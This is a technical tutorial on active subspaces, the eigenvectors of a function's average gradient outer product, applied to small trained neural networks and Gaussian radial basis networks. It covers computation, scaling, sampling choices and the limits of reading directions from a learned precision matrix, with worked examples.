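# Active-subspace projections of small neural networks: how to make them and what their eigenvalues show

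## What an active subspace is

An active subspace is a small set of directions in a function's input space along which its output changes most, on average. The name comes from engineering, where a computer simulation may have dozens or hundreds of input parameters. The idea also applies to a trained neural network, because once training has fixed the weights, the network is a function that maps a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_m) to a number f(x). Such a function is easy to plot when it has one or two inputs. When it has thirty, we can plot it only if the output is nearly flat in all but one or two directions. We can find those directions by computing the function's first derivatives and building one matrix from them.

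### The gradient matrix

The gradient of f at a point x, written ∇f(x), is the column vector of its m partial derivatives. Its i-th entry is the rate at which the output changes when only xᵢ changes. The dot product of the gradient with a vector w of length one, wᵀ∇f(x), is the slope of f in the direction w. A classifier usually has several outputs, one raw score (a logit) per class, and each has its own gradient, so the analyst must choose one output before starting.

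One gradient describes f near one point. Describing f over its whole range of inputs calls for an average, and averaging the gradients themselves works badly because slopes of opposite sign cancel. The function x² has a mean slope of zero between −1 and 1, though it is hardly flat there. Squaring the slopes first avoids the cancellation. With many inputs, the counterpart of squaring is the outer product: the column ∇f times the row ∇fᵀ, which gives an m × m table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th partial derivatives. The average of these tables over the inputs is the gradient matrix,

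C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ],

where E stands for the average over some chosen probability distribution of inputs. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active Subspace Methods in Theory and Practice*, build the standard method on this matrix. Machine-learning papers often call it the expected, or average, gradient outer product.

An eigenvector of C is a direction that C stretches without turning: Cw = λw. The stretch factor λ is the eigenvalue. Because C is symmetric, it has m eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and none of the eigenvalues is negative. By convention they run from largest to smallest, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_m. Their meaning follows in two lines. Let w be an eigenvector of length one, so that wᵀw = 1. Then

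λ = λ wᵀw = wᵀCw

wᵀCw = E[wᵀ∇f ∇fᵀw] = E[(wᵀ∇f)²].

The last expression is the slope of f in the direction w, squared and averaged, so each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope of f along its eigenvector. No direction has a larger mean squared slope than the first eigenvector, and an eigenvalue of exactly zero means that f does not change along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues add up to the mean squared length of the gradient, so we can describe the first one or two by their share of that total. Because the eigenvalues are mean squares, a direction whose typical slope is a tenth of another's has a hundredth of its eigenvalue, and a plot of eigenvalues falls more steeply than a plot of the slopes would.

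C depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on f. For example, f = x₁² + x₂ has gradient (2x₁, 1). If both inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the mean squared slopes are 4/3 along x₁ and 1 along x₂, so x₁ comes first. If x₁ is instead uniform between −½ and ½, its mean squared slope drops to 1/3, and x₂ comes first.

The active subspace is the span of the first n eigenvectors, which form the columns of a matrix W₁. The remaining eigenvectors form the columns of W₂. Every input x then has coordinates y = W₁ᵀx and z = W₂ᵀx, which Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing Active Subspaces with Monte Carlo*, call the active and inactive variables. This change of coordinates is a rotation and loses no information, since x = W₁y + W₂z. Ignoring z and treating f as a function of y alone can introduce an error, and the discarded eigenvalues bound that error.

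*Learning Active Subspaces and Discovering Important Features* (D'Agostino, Ilievski and Shoemaker, 2023) uses "active subspace" for the leading eigenvectors of a different matrix, the precision matrix P that a Gaussian radial basis network learns. Such a network adds up bell-shaped bumps. P describes the curvature (second derivatives) of the exponent in the formula for one bump, whereas C averages products of first derivatives of the whole model. The two matrices can give different subspaces, so it is worth checking which one a paper on radial basis networks uses.

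### Two inputs, one direction

Constantine and colleagues introduce the method with the function f = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), where both inputs range from −1 to 1. The usual way to simplify such a function is to rank its inputs and drop the weak ones. From the origin, where f = 1, increasing x₁ by 0.1 raises f to 1.0725, and the same increase in x₂ raises it to 1.0305, so x₁ looks more important. Sobol' indices, a global method that divides the variance of the output among the inputs, give the same ranking. For uniform inputs, the total variance is 0.2333, of which x₁ accounts for 0.1915 (about 82%) and x₂ for 0.0361 (about 15%). The remaining 2% or so comes from the two inputs jointly. An analyst using this ranking would either keep both inputs or drop x₂ and lose nearly a fifth of the variance.

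Neither choice is necessary. The gradient at every point is f(x) times the fixed vector (0.7, 0.3), so C is the average of f², about 1.443, times the outer product of that vector with itself:

C ≈ [0.707 0.303; 0.303 0.130], with the semicolon separating the two rows.

The diagonal entries are the mean squared slopes along the original axes, and they give the same ranking, with x₁ first and x₂ smaller but far from negligible. The off-diagonal entries show that the two slopes rise and fall together, which a ranking leaves out. The eigenvalues are 0.837 and 0. The first eigenvector is (0.919, 0.394), which is (0.7, 0.3) scaled to length one, and the second is (−0.394, 0.919), along which the function is constant. The function equals exp(0.762y) exactly, where y = 0.919x₁ + 0.394x₂ is the single active variable. A plot of the output against y puts every point of the square on one curve, whereas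 a plot against x₁ spreads them over a band.

### Ridge functions, multi-index models and index rank

The exponential and a single neuron are both ridge functions, which depend on their inputs through a single linear combination. A ridge function has the form f(x) = h(aᵀx), where h is a function of one variable. Its gradient is h′(aᵀx)a, which points along the same line everywhere, so C has one non-zero eigenvalue. One evaluation of the gradient is enough to find the direction, provided h′ is not zero at the chosen point.

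A multi-index model allows a few linear combinations instead of one: f(x) = g(Vᵀx), where V has r columns and g takes r numbers. By the chain rule ∇f = V∇g, and so

C = V E[∇g ∇gᵀ] Vᵀ,

which has at most r non-zero eigenvalues. It can have fewer. The function sin(u₁ + u₂) looks as though it needs two combinations, u₁ and u₂, but their sum is itself a linear combination of the inputs, and the function is a ridge function in disguise. For this reason it is safer to count from C than from the formula. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2023), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*, define the index rank of a function as the rank of its gradient matrix, that is, the number of non-zero eigenvalues. Their definition requires a gradient only at almost every input, so it covers networks built from ReLU units, whose output has kinks.

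A low index rank makes a function much easier to learn. For functions of d inputs with smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives that behave well), Parkinson and colleagues quote a best achievable mean squared error that shrinks with the number of samples n as n^(−2s/(2s+d)). When the function depends on only r directions, r replaces d in that formula. With s = 2 and d = 30, cutting the error tenfold takes about 300 million times as much data, compared with about 32 times as much if the function depends on only two directions. These are worst-case rates, and a real problem may need less data, but they explain why one might hope that a network has learned to depend on only a few directions.

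Index rank counts every nonzero eigenvalue, no matter how small, and in practice the trailing eigenvalues are usually small but not zero. Russi (2010), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experimental Data and Complex System Models*, built a test function with thirty inputs to show this. It is the sum of two quadratic functions: one of five linear combinations of the inputs, and a second, divided by 500, of the other twenty-five directions. A standard sensitivity analysis rated most or all of the thirty inputs as active. Russi used gradients to find a five-dimensional subspace close to the true one. Its error was 0.041, on a scale where 0 means that the estimate contains the true subspace and 1 means that it misses some direction completely. The search took 186 function evaluations, enough for six gradients at 31 evaluations each. For a function like this, the index rank is not very informative,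 and it is more useful to look at how fast the eigenvalues fall.

### Why principal components of the inputs are not enough

Principal component analysis, the most familiar way to reduce many dimensions to a few, also computes eigenvectors of an averaged outer product. It averages the outer product of the inputs (after subtracting their mean), so it finds the directions in which the inputs are most spread out. It does not use the model's output. In the exponential example, the inputs are spread equally in all directions over the square, so principal component analysis cannot identify the one direction along which the function varies. Russi makes the same point for inputs drawn uniformly from a cube of any dimension.

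When the inputs are unevenly spread, the method still returns an answer, but it may be wrong. Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two inputs that varies in only one direction. They reduced the training inputs to their first principal component and fitted a network to that component. The network could not recover the function, because the inputs did not spread most in the direction in which the function changed. A four-layer network that received both inputs came close to recovering it.

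As Russi observes, the active subspace method is a principal component analysis of gradients instead of inputs. Unlike standard principal component analysis, it does not subtract the mean first. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so subtracting the mean would leave a matrix of zeros and lose the only direction in which the function changes.

The scale of the inputs still affects the result. A slope is a change in output per unit of input, so if one input is in metres and another in millimetres, the eigenvectors will partly reflect that choice of units. Constantine and Gleich therefore assume that all inputs have the same range.

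### Where the method comes from

The matrix was first used in statistics. Samarov's *Exploring Regression Structure Using Nonparametric Functional Estimation* (1993) treated it as one of several "average derivative functionals", averages of products of derivatives that reveal the structure of a regression function. In regression, the function is known only through noisy samples, so its gradients have to be estimated from a preliminary fit. This is hard when there are many inputs, because the samples lie far apart. In *Structure Adaptive Approach for Dimension Reduction* (2001), Hristache, Juditsky and colleagues judged the conditions for Samarov's approach quite restrictive for real data and proposed an iterative procedure instead. It estimates a rough subspace from rough gradients, then averages over a wider range of data in the directions where the function seems flat, which improves the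 gradients and the subspace on the next pass. When the true subspace has at most three dimensions, the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of samples, which is as fast as in many ordinary estimation problems.

Russi arrived at the same calculation from mechanical engineering. His thesis dealt with slow-running models of combustion chemistry and cell biology, and he wanted faster approximations to them. He stacked gradients as the rows of a matrix, computed its singular values (whose squares, divided by the number of gradients, estimate the eigenvalues of C), and kept directions until one singular value fell to 5 or 10% of the one before it. He called the span of these directions the active subspace. Constantine, Dow and Wang took the name from him, added a theory with error bounds, and tested the method on a differential equation with 100 random parameters.

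Both lines of work continue. In statistics, *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (2023) uses a smoothed version of the gradient matrix to obtain the n^(−1/2) rate for a broad class of input distributions. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) extends the theory to gradients of a fitted kernel model. In engineering, Kundu and Wycoff's *Active Subspaces in Infinite Dimension* (2025) calls active subspace analysis the most prominent linear method of gradient-based sensitivity analysis and attributes its spread partly to software that computes gradients automatically, including deep-learning frameworks.

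A trained network is easier in this respect than Samarov's case, because the function is known exactly, it has no noise, and the software returns its gradient at any input. But the matrix then describes the network, not the process that generated the training data, which may depend on other directions.

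## Computing the gradient matrix of a trained network

Computing the gradient matrix C of a trained network requires the network, a set of inputs, and software that can differentiate an output with respect to the inputs. The weights stay fixed. The calculation is short, but choosing how to scale the inputs and where to sample them is harder, because either choice can make a function that depends on two directions look as if it depends on only one.

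### The procedure

1. Choose one scalar output f. For a regression network this is the prediction. For a classifier it is usually one logit or the difference between two (probabilities give a different matrix).
2. Put the inputs on comparable scales.
3. Choose a distribution of inputs and draw N of them, x₁, …, x_N.
4. Compute the gradient ∇f(xⱼ) at each one.
5. Average the outer products: Ĉ = (1/N) Σⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ.
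6. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Ĉ, and sort them from largest to smallest.

This is Constantine and Gleich's procedure, with the choice of output and the scaling written out as steps. They recommend a number of samples, N, that grows logarithmically with the number of inputs. A later section explains how to check that N is large enough.

Step 4 uses backpropagation, which in training applies the chain rule backwards from the loss to the weights. Here it goes from f back to the inputs, and one forward and one backward pass give all m partial derivatives. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics*, say this takes no more computation than four evaluations of f, however many inputs there are. They trained a residual network (one whose layers add corrections to their own inputs)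 to predict the drag and lift on an object from a summary of the flow around it. Backpropagation matched numerical differences to machine precision and was about a hundred times faster.

Three mistakes are easy to make at this step. The first is to differentiate the loss instead of the output. The gradient of a squared error is 2(f − t)∇f, where t is the target, so the points that the network fits best would contribute almost nothing to the average. The second is to leave the network in training mode, where dropout switches units off at random and batch normalisation makes each output depend on the other inputs in the batch. The third is to differentiate with respect to the raw inputs instead of the scaled inputs that step 2 requires.

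An analyst can replace steps 5 and 6 with Russi's method, which avoids building Ĉ by stacking the gradients as rows of a matrix and computing its singular value decomposition. The right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of Ĉ. Either method is easy for a small digit image with 784 pixels. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, Ĉ would have about 23 billion entries, whereas a thousand stacked gradients have 150 million. A ready-made routine for principal component analysis also works, but only if the analyst turns off mean subtraction. With either method, N gradients give at most N non-zero eigenvalues, and any eigenvalues beyond the first N are zero because of the sample size.

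To analyze several outputs together, Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*, replace the single gradient with the Jacobian J, which has one row of partial derivatives per output, and use the matrix E[JᵀRJ]. The matrix R sets how much each output counts. If R is the identity, the result is the sum of the outputs' separate gradient matrices. The subspace depends on R, so a plot made this way should state the R used.

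### One hidden layer

For a network with one hidden layer, we can write C in terms of the weights. Let the network have h hidden units and the output

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ σ(wₖᵀx + bₖ) + c,

where σ is the activation function, wₖ and bₖ are the input weights and bias of unit k, and vₖ is its output weight. Let W, without a subscript, be the h × m matrix whose rows are the input weights (it is unrelated to the eigenvector matrices W₁ and W₂). By the chain rule,

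∇f(x) = Σₖ vₖ σ′(wₖᵀx + bₖ) wₖ = Wᵀs(x),

where the k-th entry of s(x) is the slope of unit k's activation multiplied by its output weight. W is the same at every input, so it comes out of the average:

C = E[Wᵀs sᵀW] = WᵀAW, with Aₖₗ = vₖvₗ E[σ′(wₖᵀx + bₖ) σ′(wₗᵀx + bₗ)].

The relu activation returns its argument when positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 or 0. Aₖₗ is then vₖvₗ times the fraction of inputs at which units k and l both have slope 1. C depends on the input distribution only through A.

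The network is a multi-index model with V = Wᵀ, so the number of non-zero eigenvalues of C is at most the rank of W. The same bound holds for a deeper network whose first layer computes Wx + b. In that case, s(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the first layer's values before activation, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. For a fully connected network with 784 inputs and ten units in its first layer, C therefore has at most ten non-zero eigenvalues even before training, so a drop to zero after the tenth results from the layer's width.

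### Two relu units and an unused input

Take f = relu(x₁) + relu(x₂), with a third input that the function ignores, and let the three inputs be independent and standard normal (mean 0, variance 1). The gradient is (1 or 0, 1 or 0, 0), depending on whether x₁ and x₂ are positive. Each is positive half the time and both are positive a quarter of the time, so

C = [1/2 1/4 0; 1/4 1/2 0; 0 0 0].

The eigenvalues are 3/4, 1/4 and 0, with eigenvectors (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1). This is correct, since the network doesn't use the third input and its output varies along two directions.

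It would be a mistake to read the first eigenvector as evidence that the network combines x₁ and x₂. The function is a sum of separate functions of each input, with no interaction between them. The off-diagonal 1/4 arises because both slopes are positive on average: for independent inputs, the average of their product is ½ × ½. Binois and Picheny (2024), in *Combining additivity and active subspaces for high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling*, give a less symmetric example, another sum of one-variable functions, for which

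C ≈ [20672 −5268; −5268 40684].

Its leading eigenvector is about (−0.24, 0.97), which again mixes two inputs that do not interact.

### What a change of units does

Now measure x₂ in units ten times larger, as in a change from millimetres to centimetres. The recorded number is x₂/10, and the output changes ten times as fast per unit. Nothing about the network's predictions is different, but the relevant block of C becomes

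[0.5 2.5; 2.5 50],

with eigenvalues of about 50.1 and 0.37, and the third is still 0. The first eigenvalue's share of the total has risen from 75% to 99%, and an analyst looking only at the eigenvalues would conclude that one direction is enough.

A single direction summarizes f less well after the change of units. The best curve through a plot of f against the first active variable accounts for 85% of the output's variance in the original units, but 78% in the new ones. This is because the new active variable, when expressed in the original units, weights x₂ about twice as heavily as x₁, although f depends on both in the same way.

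The general rule follows from the chain rule. Let the new inputs be x̃ = Dx, where D is an invertible matrix. The same function in the new coordinates is f(D⁻¹x̃), its gradient is D⁻ᵀ∇f, where D⁻ᵀ is the transpose of D⁻¹, and so

C̃ = D⁻ᵀ C D⁻¹.

For a change of units, D is diagonal with entries dᵢ, and each entry of C becomes Cᵢⱼ/(dᵢdⱼ). In the example, d₂ = 1/10, which multiplies the diagonal entry for x₂ by 100. Since D is invertible, C̃ has the same number of non-zero eigenvalues as C, so the index rank does not change, but the eigenvalue decay and the spectral gap may. An analyst could make any input that the function uses rank first by choosing a large enough unit for it.

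The usual remedy is to give all inputs the same spread, measured by either range or variance. *Computing Active Subspaces Efficiently with Gradient Sketching* (Constantine, 2015) assumes equal variances. Dividing each input by its standard deviation σᵢ turns every slope into a change in output per standard deviation. The rule above gives the new entries as σᵢσⱼCᵢⱼ without recomputing the gradients. Equal variances seem the safer default for real data because, under equal ranges, one outlying value can stretch an input's range and inflate its whole row and column.

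Another option is to take logarithms of inputs that are always positive, such as lengths or pressures. Changing an input's units multiplies it by a constant, which shifts its logarithm but does not change the slopes with respect to that logarithm. *Data-driven dimensional analysis* (2017) uses active subspaces with logarithmic inputs to study physical models.

### Where to sample the inputs

The average in C is taken over an input distribution that the analyst chooses. *Sequential Learning of Active Subspaces* (Wycoff, Binois and Wild, 2019) reports that researchers have given this choice little attention beyond a rule of thumb, which is to sample uniformly if the inputs are bounded and from a Gaussian if they are not. The rule comes from engineering, where the experimenter sets the inputs. A trained network has training data, so the analyst has three main options: sample the data points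 themselves, a density fitted to them, or a box that encloses them.

The function relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) shows how much the gradient matrix can depend on the input distribution. Suppose the training inputs x₁ and x₂ are each standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9. Both are then positive 43% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent.

| Where the inputs come from | Largest eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Share of the largest |
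|---|---|---|---|
| Training points (correlation 0.9) | 0.93 | 0.07 | 93% |
| Fitted Gaussian with the full covariance | 0.93 | 0.07 | 93% |
| Fitted Gaussian that treats inputs as independent | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Box from −1 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Box from 0 to 1 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

Every row is correct for its own distribution. In the box from 0 to 1, neither unit switches off, so the function is x₁ + x₂ and varies in only one direction. At the training points, the two units are usually both on or both off. The independent Gaussian and the box from −1 to 1 include many inputs with x₁ positive and x₂ negative, which are uncommon in the training data.

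Ji, Ren and Law saw a similar effect in a trained network, a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits that was 98.86% accurate on test images (*Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace*, 2019). They sampled around a single image by adding Gaussian noise to its pixels, whose values run from 0 to 255, and computed 667 gradients by backpropagation. With a noise standard deviation of 20 or 30, the eigenvalues suggested one active direction. At 50 they suggested two, and a plot of the output against the first active variable showed much more scatter. They used the same network each time, so the number of active directions depended on how far from the image they sampled. Yang and colleagues (2026) used the other common approach, averaging over the data points themselves.

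For most questions about what a network has learned, the training points are the best place to start, because training constrained the network there and the points preserve any dependence among the inputs. Held-out points from the same source work equally well, and a large difference between the matrices computed from the two sets would be a sign of overfitting. A fitted density can supply any number of samples, but they are only as good as the fit, and a single Gaussian reproduces only means and linear correlations. Sampling from a box suits questions about arbitrary inputs but is a poor choice for images, because a random point in the box of all pixel values looks like television static.

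No sampling distribution guarantees that the sampled gradients will include every important direction. Constantine and colleagues warn that they may miss variation confined to a small part of a function's domain, and give a step function of many inputs as an extreme case. A classifier's probability can be close to a step function, nearly flat except near the boundary between two classes.

### Correlated inputs

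Sampling at the data points does not remove every difficulty. A gradient measures slopes in all directions, including directions in which there are no data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.999, as two neighbouring sensors might. One network learns f = x₁ and another learns g = 3x₁ − 2x₂. On the data their outputs differ by only about 0.09 (root mean square), so training could produce either. Their gradient matrices look quite different:

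- For f, the non-zero eigenvalue is 1 and its eigenvector is (1, 0).
- For g, the non-zero eigenvalue is 13 and its eigenvector is (0.83, −0.55).

The disagreement is entirely along (1, −1), a direction in which the data vary little. Standardising the inputs does not help because both already have variance 1.

Zahm and colleagues handle this by including the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs. Instead of Cv = λv they solve

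Cv = λΣ⁻¹v.

The eigenvalues are those of Σ^½ C Σ^½, which is the gradient matrix after whitening, a linear change of coordinates that makes the inputs uncorrelated with variance 1. A steep slope in a direction where the inputs barely vary therefore adds little to the eigenvalues. For the two networks above, the eigenvalues become 1 and 1.012, and both eigenvectors lie within a fraction of a degree of the diagonal (1, 1), along which the data lie. The coordinate for plotting an input x is vᵀΣ⁻¹x, with v scaled so that vᵀΣ⁻¹v = 1, rather than the dot product vᵀx.

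Whitening also makes the eigenvalues independent of the inputs' units. If x̃ = Dx, then Σ becomes DΣDᵀ, and the factors of D cancel in the eigenvalues. In the two-relu example with independent inputs, the eigenvalues are 3/4, 1/4 and 0 whatever units x₂ has. If an input never varies, such as a pixel that is always black, Σ has no inverse, but the analyst can still compute Σ^½ C Σ^½, which gives that input no weight.

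Zahm and colleagues prove their results for Gaussian inputs, and whitening removes only linear correlation. Whitening is not enough for one of Yang and colleagues' test cases, the flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices in a regular cycle. The network's inputs are coefficients from a principal component analysis of the flow, so they are uncorrelated by construction. But the first two trace a nearly perfect circle, and the next pairs oscillate at multiples of the same frequency, so all the data lie on or near one closed loop in a high-dimensional space. At each point on the loop, the data determine the network's slope along the loop, while the architecture and the course of training determine the slopes in every other direction. C averages over all of these slopes. Yang and colleagues assume independent inputs when they describe the method, but inputs on a loop are far from independent,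 so I would treat the resulting directions as properties of that trained network rather than of the flow.

### When gradients are not available

Sometimes an analyst can query a model but not differentiate it, for example when it runs on someone else's server. The simplest substitute is to estimate the gradient by finite differences. The analyst changes one input by a small step, divides the change in output by the step, and repeats this for each input. With m inputs, one gradient takes m + 1 evaluations.

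The finite-difference step size affects the accuracy of the eigenvalues. Constantine and Gleich tested steps of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001 on quadratic functions of ten inputs with known eigenvalues. Eigenvalues smaller than the step were less accurate than larger ones, and in some cases a large spectral gap appeared where the true eigenvalues had none. For a quadratic function, a one-sided difference adds the same error vector to every gradient (half the step times the function's pure second derivatives), so the average contains an extra direction created by the approximation. Very small steps also cause errors, because dividing by the step magnifies rounding error in the output. Repeating the calculation with two or three step sizes shows which eigenvalues are stable.

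Another approach is to fit a second model to the network's inputs and outputs and differentiate that model. A linear regression gives one direction, its vector of coefficients. For the two-relu function this vector is (½, ½, 0), which matches the first eigenvector, but for x² on a symmetric range it is zero.

A Gaussian process is a more flexible regression model that gives a mean and a variance for both the output and its derivatives at every input. Wycoff and colleagues show that for common choices of the process, C has an exact formula that requires no further sampling. The formula adds the averaged outer product of the mean gradient to the averaged covariance of the gradient, so uncertainty about the gradient raises the eigenvalues. The input points used for fitting need not come from the distribution that defines C. The main limitation is that an unmodified Gaussian process works poorly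 with more than a few tens of input variables.

The length scales of the fitted process describe how quickly the output varies along each input, but using them instead of C to judge importance can rank the inputs wrongly. Wycoff and colleagues compared the two methods on 0.1 sin(20x₁) − 4x₂², with both inputs between 0 and 1. The length scale was shorter for x₁ (0.069 against 0.37), which is usually taken to mean that x₁ is more important, but x₁ accounts for only about 0.3% of the output's variance. When they used the matrix C from the same fitted process, x₂ ranked first, with an eigenvalue about ten times larger.

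Regression trees need a different method because their output is constant within each leaf, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Wycoff (2024), in *Regression Trees Know Calculus*, estimates slopes from the splits. When a node splits on input xᵢ, the difference between the mean outputs on the two sides, divided by half the node's width along xᵢ, approximates the slope along xᵢ. Each node inherits the slopes for the other inputs from the nodes above it. Averaging the outer products of the slope vectors over the nodes, weighted by how much of the input distribution falls in each, gives an estimate of C. For smooth functions, this estimate approaches the true matrix as the data and the number of splits grow. An input the tree has not split on gets a slope of zero, so a shallow tree can make a function appear to depend on fewer directions than it does.

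## Training a Gaussian radial basis network that learns its own directions

The methods so far find directions in a finished model. A Gaussian radial basis network can learn them during training, because its formula contains a matrix that stretches and rotates the input space, and training adjusts this matrix along with the other parameters. D'Agostino and colleagues (*Neural Networks*, 2024) take the active subspace from the eigenvectors of this matrix, called the precision matrix P, without computing gradients of the finished model. This works well on their small examples, but P and the gradient matrix C can rank the same two directions in opposite orders.

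### The network and its loss

The network has one hidden layer. Its m-th unit has a centre c_m in the input space and produces a bump,

φ_m(x) = exp(−½ (x − c_m)ᵀP(x − c_m)),

which equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 away from it. The output is a weighted sum of the bumps, f(x) = Σ_m w_m φ_m(x). (Here m numbers the bumps, not the inputs.) All the bumps share one P, so they have the same shape and orientation and differ only in position and height. Along an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue γ, the width of a bump, measured as the standard deviation of the Gaussian curve, is 1/√γ. With P = diag(4, 1), for example, each bump has a width of 0.5 along x₁ and 1 along x₂. An eigenvalue of zero makes the bumps infinitely wide, so the network ignores that direction.

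P must not have a negative eigenvalue, since the bumps would then grow without limit. D'Agostino and colleagues ensure this by writing P = UᵀU, where U is upper triangular, and training the entries of U. For thirty inputs, U has 465 entries. The loss for regression is

½ Σₙ (yₙ − f(xₙ))² + ½ λ_u‖u‖² + ½ λ_w‖w‖²,

where u lists the entries of U, w lists the weights, and λ_u and λ_w set the strength of the two penalties. They added the penalties because the unpenalised network sometimes learned very sharp peaks, with large entries in P. The penalty on U has a simple meaning. The sum of the squared entries of U is the trace of UᵀU, which is the sum of the eigenvalues of P, so training pays the same price for a unit of eigenvalue in any direction.

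The centres can be fixed before training, at random data points or at cluster centres found by k-means. They can also be trained with everything else, optionally with a third penalty on their positions. Neither approach was clearly better in the experiments. D'Agostino and colleagues trained both versions with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, for up to 10,000 epochs. They used cross-validation to choose the learning rate, the penalties and the number of centres, which ranged from 2 to 32 for classification and from 8 to 128 for regression. The penalty on U usually affected accuracy more than the penalty on the weights. They name nine of the twenty datasets on which the best test results came with λ_w = 0. This setting affects how far one can trust the eigenvalues of P.

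### Earlier models with a learned matrix

In 1990, Poggio and Girosi's *Extensions of a Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* had already given radial basis networks movable centres and an adjustable weighted norm, which is a learned way of measuring distance between inputs. Vivarelli and Williams, in *Discovering hidden features with Gaussian processes regression*, used the same matrix, again written as UᵀU, in the covariance function of a Gaussian process. The mean prediction of such a process is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred at each training point, so what follows about P also applies to it.

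Vivarelli and Williams used the eigenvalues mainly to count the directions in which the target function varied. For a sine wave running diagonally across two inputs, one eigenvalue was of order 10 and the other of order 10⁻⁴. When they restricted the matrix to be diagonal, which allows a separate width for each input but no rotation, both eigenvalues were of order 10, so they did not indicate a single direction. For a sum of three sigmoid functions of ten inputs, the full matrix had three large eigenvalues after training on 512 points, and their eigenvectors spanned nearly the right subspace.

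The full matrix needs enough data, however. With ten inputs, the model with a full matrix had 57 parameters. For at least one of the ten training sets of 128 points, its squared error was about three times that of the model with a diagonal matrix.

### The toy problems

D'Agostino and colleagues first tried their network on problems with two inputs, where one can draw the fitted function and the eigenvectors in the same picture.

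The first problem has 100 points in total, drawn from two Gaussian classes with means (1, 1) and (2.8, 2.8) and the same covariance matrix, [0.81 0.72; 0.72 0.66]. For a network with two k-means centres, the first eigenvalue made up almost all of the eigenvalue total, and its eigenvector was perpendicular to the contours of the fitted function. The importance score, described below, was higher for x₂ than for x₁.

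This ranking is correct, though not obvious from the means, which differ equally in both inputs. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the ideal classifier uses a linear score, which here is −6.7x₁ + 10x₂ plus a constant. Its direction, (−0.55, 0.83), is 79 degrees from the line joining the two means. The classes are long and thin along nearly the same diagonal as that line, so a small difference in position across the diagonal distinguishes them much better than the same difference along it.

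In the second problem, the classes are two interleaved half-moons, again with 100 points. The network had 16 centres, and the first eigenvalue's share was about 0.8. The first eigenvector lay almost along x₁ and the second almost along x₂. A curved boundary needs both directions, so one would expect a share well below 1.

The two regression problems used the ridge functions sin(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) and sin(0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂). For the first, the network found one direction and gave the inputs equal importance. For the second, it gave more importance to x₂.

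In all four problems, each reported share is a fraction of the sum of P's eigenvalues. Whether these shares also describe the slopes of f depends on what an eigenvalue of P measures.

### Curvature of the exponent

The exponent of a bump is −½(x − c_m)ᵀP(x − c_m), so its matrix of second derivatives (its Hessian) is −P at every x and for every bump. Each eigenvalue of P is therefore the size of the exponent's curvature along the corresponding eigenvector. D'Agostino and colleagues state this correctly, but it does not follow, as they conclude, that the top eigenvector is "the direction in which f is most globally sensitive", because this curvature belongs to the exponent and f is a sum of exponentials.

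Differentiating the model itself twice gives

∇²f(x) = Σ_m w_m φ_m(x) [P(x − c_m)(x − c_m)ᵀP − P].

At the centre of an isolated bump, this is −w_m P, so the model's curvature there is proportional to P. Elsewhere, the first term in the brackets also contributes, neighbouring bumps overlap, and weights of opposite sign partly cancel.

A simpler check is to double every weight. This doubles every slope of f and quadruples every eigenvalue of C, but leaves P unchanged. If several outputs share one P but have separate weights, each has its own gradient matrix, and P cannot match all of them.

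### From P to the gradient matrix

The gradient of one bump is ∇φ_m(x) = −φ_m(x)P(x − c_m). Adding up the bumps with their weights and taking P outside the sum gives

∇f(x) = −P s(x), with s(x) = Σ_m w_m φ_m(x)(x − c_m).

The vector s(x) adds up the displacements from the centres to x, each multiplied by the weight and current height of its bump. P is the same at every input, so it comes out of the average, as W did for the network with one hidden layer:

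C = E[P s sᵀ P] = P E[s sᵀ] P.

All the information about weights, centres and the input distribution is in the middle factor. For an eigenvector v of P with eigenvalue γ, the mean squared slope of f along v is

vᵀCv = γ² E[(vᵀs)²].

If γ = 0, this is zero, so any eigenvector of P with eigenvalue zero is also an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue zero. Reading directions from P is sound to this extent, because the network cannot depend on a direction that P removes.

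The reverse does not hold in practice. A large γ can go with a negligible mean squared slope if the second factor is small enough. (An eigenvalue of C that is *exactly* zero is rarer. Any bump eventually dies away along a direction that P does not remove, so a finite sum of bumps cannot stay constant along it for ever unless f is zero everywhere. C can still have an extra zero if the inputs occupy only a thin slice of the space, such as a line on which one of the slopes happens to vanish.)

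### Equal bumps in a row

In this example, P = diag(4, 1), so x₁ is the top direction, with 80% of the eigenvalue total. The 17 centres are on the x₁ axis at −4, −3.5, …, 4, and every bump has a weight of 1. The inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in both coordinates.

The bumps are 0.5 wide along x₁ and 0.5 apart, so they overlap heavily and add up to a nearly flat ridge:

f(x) ≈ 2.507 exp(−½x₂²).

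The top eigenvector of P points along x₁, even though the function depends, for practical purposes, only on x₂. The output varies along x₁ by only about one part in a hundred million from peak to trough.

The table shows how the mean squared slopes change when the centres and weights change but P stays the same. C is diagonal in each row, so the mean squared slopes are its eigenvalues.

| Network with P = diag(4, 1) | Mean squared slope along x₁ | Mean squared slope along x₂ |
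|---|---|---|
| One bump at the origin, weight 1 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 17 bumps, all with weight 1 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.19 |
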